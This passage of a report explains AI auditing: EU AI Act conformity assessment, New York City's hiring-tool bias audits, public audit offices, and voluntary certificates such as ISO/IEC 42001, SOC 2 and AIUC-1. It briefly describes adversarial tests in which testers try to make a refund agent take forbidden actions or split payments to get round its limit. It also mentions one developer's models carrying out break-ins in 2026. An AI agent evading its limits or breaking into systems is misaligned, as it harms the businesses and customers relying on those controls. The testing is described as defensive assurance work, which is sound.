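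For products, the AI Act mostly adds AI requirements to checks that manufacturers already undergo. Recital 20 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act in July, explains that a high-risk AI component does not automatically mean a notified body must assess the product. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law covering their product allows it.

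| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | **A notified body**, or a public authority if the users are police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | 2 December 2027 |
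| Medical devices and other products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often **a notified body** | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires | 2 August 2028, through rules the Commission has yet to add to that law |

The dates in the table are new. Before the omnibus, the requirements for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. EU legislators postponed both dates because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that oversee the Act.

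Systems that reach the market before the deadline have even longer to comply. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool to an employer in November 2027 can keep selling that model without any conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning in use. The notified body's judgement of that plan may therefore matter as much as its judgement of the system at the time of the assessment.

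The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven Annex III areas without a new act of Parliament. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Until the Commission extends the requirement, the AI Act's conformity rules do not require a company that sells hiring software in Europe to hire an auditor, though it may do so to reassure customers.

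### Medical devices and the supply of notified bodies

Most of the outside assessment that the EU's AI Act requires will probably concern health care. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients generally needs a notified body's approval. When that software contains AI, it generally also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. A notified body that already examines the clinical evidence for a scanner will also have to examine, for instance, the data used to develop its image-reading model.

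The Council of the EU counts 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the separate regulation on diagnostic tests such as blood tests. These bodies are the most likely assessors of medical AI, but the figures do not count bodies designated under the AI Act. To be designated under the Act, a body must prove additional competence, as HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) notes in discussing a notified body "bottleneck". *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the procedure assigned to a system also affects the requirements its assessor must meet.

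Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, expected countries to start designating assessors only after further EU and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and assess the devices. Team-NB's members would do this work and have an interest in longer deadlines, but the EU's experience with its Medical Device Regulation supports their concern. According to the Council, too few notified bodies and unprepared manufacturers created a risk that critical devices would disappear from the market, and the EU extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. The same bodies may therefore still be assessing those older devices when the AI requirements take effect.

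The omnibus is meant to ease the shortage. A body already designated under a product law can submit a single application for several designations, and it may assess high-risk AI in those products if its existing designation covered certain points on independence and competence. Under the regulation, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Both periods end about six months before the requirements for devices begin, so a body whose application is still pending in August 2028 could lack the authority to assess AI in devices.

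Germany's upper house cleared the country's law implementing the EU AI Act in July 2026. In *KI-MIG* (2026), TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, welcomed the choice of the Federal Network Agency as the main supervisor and asked the government to set up the process for designating notified bodies quickly.

The AI Act may no longer cover medical devices in 2028. The political deal on the omnibus in May 2026 kept them under the high-risk rules while exempting industrial AI after pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) shows that the device industry had wanted a single route through the medical device laws instead. A separate reform of those laws has reopened the issue. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September of a "sector exit" from the AI Act. On 3 December the European Parliament's health committee voted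 on the reform, and TÜV-Verband complained that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a financial interest because they sell those checks, but the reform could remove much of the work that notified bodies are now preparing for.

The United States relies less on private assessors for medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews most higher-risk devices itself, but it lets accredited outside organisations review some low- and moderate-risk ones. So an American maker of diagnostic software may face a demanding outside check without hiring an auditor.

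Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, resembles the European approach. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before use. For systems on a list that the prime minister draws up, a registered or recognised assessment body must issue the certificate. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. The government can add a category of system to the list without rewriting the law, so demand for outside assessors will depend mainly on how many systems the list covers.

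### What New York City requires of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the longest-running law that makes private companies obtain an outside audit of an AI system. The city council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year.

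The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and may not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The law does not require auditors to have a licence or any particular qualification. The auditor must at least compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require tests for age or disability, although other laws prohibit employers from discriminating on those grounds.

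Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, including the audit date, the data source, and the number of people and the figures for each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. It can keep the full audit report private. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

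The rules specify the calculations more precisely than how to conduct the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as data from certain years, as long as the summary discloses this. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and publish different figures for the same tool.

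### The impact ratio

The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members the tool selected. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for jobs at a retailer, and its screening tool passes 200 of the men and 120 of the women to the next round.

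- The men's selection rate is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20 per cent.
- The women's selection rate is 120 ÷ 800, or 15 per cent.
- The women's impact ratio is 15 ÷ 20, or **0.75**. The men's is 1, because theirs is the higher rate.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

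Readers often compare the result with 0.8 because federal guidelines from 1978 on employee selection generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure may be disadvantaging a group. The retailer's tool falls slightly short of this rule of thumb. It would have reached 0.8 if it had passed eight more women.

However, Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the retailer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool without breaking this law. A low ratio might help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim under other laws, so employers still have a reason to care about the result. But applicants can't tell from an employer's claim of a "completed bias audit" whether the tool treated them fairly.

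The ratio also does not account for sample size. If the tool had passed 20 of 100 men and 12 of 80 women, the ratio would still be 0.75. Yet if men and women were equally likely to be selected, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 38 per cent of samples of that size. With the retailer's actual numbers, it would appear in about 0.6 per cent. Interpreting the ratio therefore requires knowing the number of applicants.

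Pooled data can hide differences between employers. The city's rules let employers that use the same tool rely on one audit of their combined records, provided that each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose two employers each screen 500 men and 500 women. The tool passes 100 men and 60 women at one employer, and 60 men and 100 women at the other. At each employer, one sex passes at 0.6 times the rate of the other, but the combined records show 160 men and 160 women passing, a ratio of 1.

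The ratio also cannot show whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its ratio would be close to 1 in a large enough sample. A low ratio may reflect bias in the tool, differences in applicants' qualifications, or both. To separate these causes, an auditor would need to know how the applicants would have performed in the job, and employers rarely have that information about people they rejected.

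The data on sex and race may also be poor, because many applicants decline to give these details and the rules don't allow auditors to guess them. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reviews audits conducted under the law and describes software built to automate the required tests. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, a firm that sells such audits, but they still identify the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered as problems for cities that might copy New York.

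### How the law has worked

The best-known study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), dates from the law's first year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that applicants should be able to find. Only 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice about the use of a tool. The 373 employers without a posted audit had not necessarily broken the law.

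An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring algorithm, or might use one that the law does not cover. New York City's Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If a recruiter treats the tool's score as one factor among several, no more important than an interview, the employer can conclude that it needs no audit. It does not have to report that conclusion to the city or explain it to applicants.

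Outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this condition "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools in general may really have ratios that high, but employers with worse results could have stopped using a tool or decided that the law did not cover them. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

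The city has more power to investigate than students searching the web, but it does not appear to have found much more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit in which he called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reported. Some employers might have had a good explanation, but a difference that large suggests that the department's checks were too shallow to detect potential violations.

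The department had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Applicants to these employers often do not know that a tool screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The Comptroller's audit also found inconsistent handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, most of which the department agreed to adopt.

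Better enforcement would help with employers that ignore the law, but others could still conclude that the law's definition exempts them. The city could fix that by requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to publish either an audit or its reasons for not needing one, which would give inspectors a statement to check.

### Governments as buyers

Governments also buy AI, and as buyers they can demand evidence without passing a law. But the main procurement rules in the United States, California and Britain seldom require an outside audit of the AI itself. They rely instead on the vendor's disclosures (first-party checks) and the agency's own checks (second-party checks).

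The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, on using AI, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs agencies to obtain contract terms that let them monitor and test what they buy. Neither memo requires the vendor to hire an outside auditor, and the reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the system.

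California asks companies that bid for state contracts to disclose generative AI on a standard form, and the department buying the system assesses the risk. British guidance suggests questions that public buyers can ask about AI in a supplier's bid or service. The National Health Service (NHS) went further on security in the assessment criteria it introduced for digital health products in 2021, which asked suppliers for a recent penetration test, in which an outside firm tries to break into the product. An NHS buyer could therefore have outside evidence that a diagnostic program resists hackers while relying on the supplier's own case that it is safe for patients.

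Vendors' disclosures are easy to collect, but the people who write them want to win the contract. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines how useful these self-reports are for vetting public-sector AI. A buyer can make them more useful by asking for facts it can check, such as error rates on a named set of test cases, and by reserving the right to repeat the test. Small towns and school districts may lack the staff to do this, so they would gain the most from an outside report that many buyers could share.

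Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to score a system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV. At level II or above, the department must have qualified experts review the system and must publish a summary of their review before using the system. The reviewers may come from universities, non-profit groups, contractors or other parts of government, so the review is external but not always third-party.

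### Public audit offices

Public audit offices do not depend on fees from the bodies they examine. They usually report to a legislature or the voters, have a legal right to documents, and can audit an agency even if it objects. Several now examine their governments' AI.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on nine algorithms that government bodies used. It checked each one against published criteria for accountability, the quality of the model and data, privacy, security and ethics. Six failed at least one of the basic requirements. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crimes would occur. Nine algorithms are too few to support an estimate for the whole Dutch government, but the responsible ministers learned which systems to fix.

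Other audit offices have had to start by finding out which systems exist. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that 20 of the 23 federal agencies it reviewed together had about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Fifteen agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data in their inventories of AI uses. An auditor who works from such a list cannot choose a representative sample of systems to test and may miss the riskiest ones.

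New York's Comptroller found the same weakness at state level in an April 2025 audit of the agencies responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*. The agencies used AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications. In a statement republished by Public Personnel Law (2025), the Comptroller described insufficient central guidance and "no inventory of what AI the state is using".

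His audits of New York City show how slowly an audit office can bring about change, because it can recommend improvements but not order them. In February 2023 he found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). In 2026 he raised further concerns, including the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more AI, reporting it more fully, or both, and only a check of their systems could show what the list still leaves out.

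## Why do companies buy AI audits that no law requires, and what do they get?

The best-documented reason companies buy voluntary AI audits is that business customers want them before signing a contract. Insurers, boards and the prospect of new laws add to the demand. Most of the evidence on these motives comes from firms that sell audits, and they describe the demand without measuring it.

The three main products companies can buy are an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC-1 is newer and adds technical tests of AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as paying a refund. All three can give a customer useful evidence, but none guarantees that a system is safe.

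### Customers who want proof

Before buying software, a business usually checks the supplier's security, often with a long questionnaire. If 60 shops each sent 200 questions to Tern, the refund chatbot company, its staff would have to write 12,000 answers, and the shops would have only Tern's word for them. One report from an outside auditor could replace many of those answers and would be easier to believe.

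Accountants' reports on cloud and payroll providers already serve this purpose. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* explains that organisations use them to learn about a supplier's controls and, in some cases, to decide whether to start or continue doing business with it. The customer's financial auditors may also rely on the reports. KPMG sells such reports, but its account is plausible because customers can seldom inspect every supplier themselves.

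Audits of customers can also lead to audits of their suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, tells auditors in its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* to confirm that a company's procurement policies and contracts include audit requirements for vendors. A retailer that wants to do well in such an audit has a reason to require Tern to be audited, and Tern may then require the same of the developer of its underlying model.

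It is harder to tell how many customers want an audit of the AI itself. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* suggests only that companies selling AI to large businesses "may find" that independent assurance supports trust. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report in which AICPA, the American accountants' body, and its Canadian counterpart attribute the demand to the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their decisions. PwC and the two bodies' members would profit from that demand, so these statements are weak evidence of how often suppliers lose sales because they lack an audit.

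A company can gauge demand for an audit by counting the customers who have asked for one. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, considers requests from buyers the clearest reason to pursue that certificate.

### Insurers and the gaps in their policies

Many business insurance policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover losses it causes. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers had not addressed the subject and that claims could end in dispute.

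If a fraudster talked Tern's chatbot into paying $400,000 in false refunds, Tern's cyber insurer might argue that nobody broke into a computer, while the insurer that covers its professional mistakes might call the loss a cyberattack. A chatbot that only answered questions could not have lost the money this way. Rosanes (2026) warned in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers had not designed conventional policies for agents and that disputes might already be forming.

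Some insurers are removing the ambiguity by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Others now cover AI explicitly. The specialist insurer CFC added it to its intellectual property policy in September (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Policies written specifically for AI are also becoming more common, according to *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026). But much of the risk is still spread across older kinds of policy, including cyber, professional liability and directors' liability.

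An audit could help an insurer set a premium. Insurers normally estimate future losses from past claims, but they have few claims for AI agents, so evidence about a company's controls may be the best substitute. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, has built its business on this idea. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would offer standards, audits and liability cover together. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compared the plan to car safety, where independent bodies rather than Toyota run the crash tests.

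The comparison with crash tests is imperfect because a car maker sells many near-identical copies of the tested car, while a software company can change an AI agent the week after its audit. An insurer that relies on a certificate therefore also needs to hear about later changes to the agent.

There is little public evidence that certificates make insurance cheaper. LRQA, an assurance firm that sells services related to AIUC-1, reports that certification "unlocked" a policy for voice agents made by ElevenLabs, but this is one case and concerns access to insurance rather than its price. Before paying for a certificate, Tern should ask its insurer whether having one would lower the premium or remove an exclusion.

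### Boards, investors and future laws

PwC also reports that boards, auditors and regulators have begun to ask companies about their AI, and that technology and risk executives often sponsor outside assurance. Directors answer for a company's risks but learn about them mostly from the managers who run the systems. An outside report gives directors a second account, and if something goes wrong, it may help them show that they took the risk seriously.

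There is less evidence about investors. A hidden defect in Tern's chatbot could make the company worth less, so an investor has a reason to want an audit. But someone about to buy a large stake can usually demand documents and interviews directly, and may prefer an investigation designed for that purchase.

Some companies want to prepare for laws that haven't taken effect yet. The European Union's requirements for most high-risk systems begin in December 2027, and a company that has already listed its AI systems, assessed their risks and kept records will have less to do. LRQA advertises AIUC-1 as putting principles from the EU's AI Act and other frameworks into practice. But neither AIUC-1 nor ISO/IEC 42001 can replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires for each high-risk system. In California, a voluntary audit may also become useful evidence in court, because SB 813 makes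 some audits relevant to whether a company took reasonable care.

Banks may feel pressure earlier. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted on sound practices for the use of AI in finance. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July, the draft discusses rights to audit suppliers, certificates, and pooled audits, in which several customers share one audit. These practices are not law, but a bank that adopts them will probably put them into its contracts. A software company that sells to banks could therefore face them before any regulator imposes them.

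### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Companies certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, will recognise its structure because ISO uses the same framework for all its management standards.

Tern first chooses the audit's scope, which could be the whole company or only the team that runs the refund chatbot. If Tern also used AI to screen job applicants, a narrow scope could exclude that from the audit. The certificate states the scope, which a customer should read first.

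Tern then sets up the management system. It puts people in charge of AI risks, assesses those risks, and considers how the chatbot could affect the shoppers who use it. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and the reporting of problems. In a "statement of applicability", Tern records which controls it applies and why it left out the rest. It must also audit itself, and its senior managers must review the results.

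The certifier starts with a document review, known as stage 1. Its auditors read the policies, risk assessments and statement of applicability to check whether Tern is ready for the full audit. If Tern has forgotten to do its internal audit, it can still correct this cheaply.

In stage 2, which usually takes place at least partly on site, the auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. They might pick five changes Tern made to the chatbot in the past year, ask to see the risk assessment for each one, and interview the engineer who approved it. They check only a sample, so they can miss problems outside it.

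Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a "nonconformity". If one of the five risk assessments lacked a date, they would probably call it minor. If Tern had assessed none of the five changes, they would probably call it major, because Tern would have a procedure but not be following it. Tern must correct a major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction, before Tern can get its certificate. For a minor one, Tern only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. People at the certifier who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

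The certificate lasts three years, and Tern needs a full reassessment to renew it. Until then, the certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is smaller than the first audit. According to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (shashankvaidya99, 2026), an online guide to the standard, surveillance audits always cover how the organisation monitors and improves its system, and auditors look closely at AI systems added since stage 2. An AI incident or a change of scope can lead to an extra audit.

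A well-managed company can still sell a weak product. Tern could pass the audit despite the 60 wrong answers in 1,000 from its earlier evaluation if it recorded them, judged them acceptable under its own risk policy and assigned somebody to improve the score. The guide lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the certificate's holders. The certificate did not cover how Anthropic's models behaved, so their break-ins in 2026 do not show that the company's certifier was careless.

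### The standard for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 is the 2025 standard for certifiers of AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which covers impartiality, complaints and the stages of an audit. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team has to know and how much time the audit should take.

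The rules on audit time protect customers as well as certifiers. Without them, a certifier could win Tern's business by offering a two-day audit when its competitors quoted six days, and the certificate would look the same.

Tern can choose a certifier that an accreditation body has checked. BSI, the British standards and certification company, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three such bodies, in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A company can also buy a certificate from a certifier with no accreditation, so a customer should look for the accreditation body's mark.

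### What a SOC 2 report contains

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, a licensed accountant checks a service company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, the accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. Every examination covers security, and the company chooses which of the other four to add.

Reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Suppose Tern's rules allow only two engineers to change the chatbot's instructions. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would check whether the system was set up to enforce this. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also check a sample of past changes for any made by somebody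 else.

A SOC 2 report describes the system, and a Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and their results, including controls that failed. Tern could receive a broadly favourable opinion even if three former employees had kept their passwords for a month, but a careful customer would find that failure in the report. Companies usually share these reports only in confidence, so shoppers rarely see them.

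The SOC 2 criteria can help an accountant establish who may change the chatbot and whether outsiders can read its transcripts. They can't help establish how often it gives the wrong refund, because they were not written to judge an AI agent's behaviour. AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the criteria in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), so customers will rely on the existing criteria for some time.

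### AIUC-1 and the accountants' new offering

AICPA has also looked beyond its own criteria. On 19 October 2026 it announced a joint offering with AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it combines established assurance work with technical tests of agents, which AIUC repeats every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC authorised to do AIUC-1 audits, and so has a commercial interest in the offering.

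AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. It addresses risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and hallucination, in which the agent makes something up.

AIUC's response to the FSB shows how the criteria apply to an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company has to restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the size or number of its transactions, and log each tool use. It may also require a person to approve sensitive actions. Testers then try to make the agent take forbidden actions or reach restricted data. For Tern, an auditor could confirm that the chatbot has a $200 refund limit, and a tester could check whether it can get around the limit by paying $150 twice.

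According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the process starts with an initial review, after which AIUC's staff help the company fix any gaps. AIUC then tests the agent against realistic attacks, and an audit of the remaining evidence follows. Outside auditors such as Schellman and BSI examine the company's policies and controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the criteria and sells insurance to certified companies, which Zeltser considers a serious conflict of interest.

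Zeltser identifies several other limits that a customer can check. AIUC-1 does not define an "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to certify and which tools and data to include. A company can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. The certificate reflects the annual audit, so a customer who wants recent evidence has to ask for the latest quarterly results.

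How the customer sets up the agent matters too. If a shop connects Tern's certified chatbot to its own payment system and raises the refund limit to $5,000, it is using a setup that nobody tested. AIUC itself told the FSB that a supplier's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

The link to insurance can also mislead customers, because the certificate alone doesn't entitle anyone to a payout. Fini's *AIUC-1*, a glossary entry for buyers of customer support software, describes the certificate as carrying "a financial guarantee as well as a paper one". A shop that wants financial protection needs to know whether Tern has bought a policy, how much it pays, and whether it covers the shop's losses or only Tern's. AIUC itself says certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

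| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | A service company's controls over its systems and clients' data | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Author of the criteria | ISO and its partner IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Examiner | A certification body, which may be accredited | A licensed accountant | An auditor accredited by AIUC, plus AIUC's own testers |
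| How often | Yearly surveillance, renewal every three years | Usually yearly | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |
| Best evidence for a customer | The scope and the accreditation mark | The tests and exceptions in a Type 2 report | The tested configuration and the latest quarterly results |
| Does it show how often the AI fails? | No | No | Only if the tests resemble the customer's use |

### What 300 clean tests prove

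If testers hold 300 conversations with Tern's chatbot and find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

If a chatbot fails each conversation with probability *p*, and the conversations are independent, it passes all 300 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a chatbot that fails 1 per cent of the time, that probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so testers would see a clean result about once in 20 attempts.

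If none of the 300 tests fails, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is about 0.0099, or just under 1 per cent. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this limit. A failure rate of 1 per cent would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. The true number may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that.

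| Independent tests, no failures | Highest failure rate still open at 95% confidence | Failures that would mean in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 10,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 10 |

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A shop might accept 1,000 clumsy answers about delivery times, but not 1,000 customers' addresses sent to strangers. Showing that a failure is very rare takes many tests, so it is often better to make the worst failures impossible, for instance by giving the chatbot no access to other customers' addresses.

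The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and that testers notice every failure, and testers can easily break both assumptions. If they wrote 30 questions and reworded each ten times, the 300 conversations might provide little more information than 30, and the failure rate could then be almost 10 per cent. If a program grades the conversations and overlooks half of the wrong answers, the true rate could be about 2 per cent.

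Test results for one model can't show how often its replacement will fail. Suppose Tern's supplier replaces the underlying model the day after the test, and the new one fails in 3 per cent of conversations. The 300 clean results apply only to the old chatbot. If the chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a quarter, about 3,000 could go wrong before the next quarterly test. AIUC therefore recommends that companies reassess the affected controls after a material change instead of waiting for a scheduled date. Its list of such changes includes a new model version, new instructions, new tools and a different group of customers.

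Tests can similarly miss failures that affect unusual users. Suppose the testers posed only as shoppers with an order number, but the chatbot fails in 30 per cent of conversations with gift recipients, who have none. If gift recipients account for 2 per cent of conversations, the tests would miss 600 failures in every 100,000 conversations, however many tests were run. At a gift shop where they account for half of conversations, the tests would miss 15,000 failures in every 100,000, and the certificate would look the same.

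Attackers are harder still to represent in a sample. A fraudster who discovers a weakness that appears in only one ordinary conversation in 50,000 can exploit it all day. This is why AIUC-1 includes adversarial tests, which LRQA says number in the thousands every quarter. These tests can show whether the agent resists the attacks that the testers tried. But a customer can't use the number of tests in the calculation above to get a failure rate for ordinary use, because the testers deliberately chose hard cases.

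Besides a score, a useful test report should therefore state the agent's version and settings, how the testers chose the conversations, who graded them, and how many failed.

### Do certificates mainly help sales?

Vendors use AIUC-1 certification in their marketing. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026) announced that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn it. In November BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG advertises itself as the first of the Big Four accounting firms with an AIUC-1 certified AI product. Nearly all companies can be first if they define their categories narrowly enough, and customers learn nothing from these claims about how well the companies' agents performed.

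A company that wants a certificate for its marketing has a reason to look for the quickest audit. SOC 2 shows how this can affect quality. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility*, accountants complained that software vendors' marketing pressured audit firms to cut corners. Sean Linton, who chairs AICPA's SOC 2 working group, saw signs that "'fast and easy' may come at the expense of quality and objectivity". AICPA responded by planning closer monitoring. From June 2026, its staff intended to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. AIUC-1 could face similar pressure, because vendors choose their auditors there too.

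Defenders of certificates can reply that preparing for one improves a company whatever its motive. To pass, Tern has to find out which AI systems it runs, decide who is responsible for each, and keep records that an outsider can check. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the standard requires companies to plan for AI failures and name the people who will handle them. AIUC-1 also requires outside tests for hallucinations at least every three months. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a company must record the testers' qualifications and independence, the scope and results of the tests, and the deadlines for fixing what they found.

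Keeping an accurate list of AI systems can be hard. Many American federal agencies have failed to do it, and private companies may do no better. An engineer at Tern who compiles such a list might discover that one shop still uses a two-year-old, unmaintained version of the chatbot. Tern could have found this without paying an auditor, but routine work is easy to postpone until an outsider sets a deadline.

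The reply is persuasive only if the company acts on its records. A customer can check by asking Tern for a failure its testers found in one quarter and the result of the same test in the next. If Tern fixed the problem, the certificate has done some good, even if the sales department ordered it. That wouldn't show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others, but insurers that cover both kinds may eventually have the claims data to find out.

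## What does an audit of a frontier AI developer involve?

An auditor and a frontier developer first agree on what to examine, and the developer gives the auditor access to some of its models, records and staff. The auditor checks the developer's claims, runs or repeats tests, and drafts a report. The developer checks the draft for errors and confidential information before publication. The work can take a few weeks or many months.

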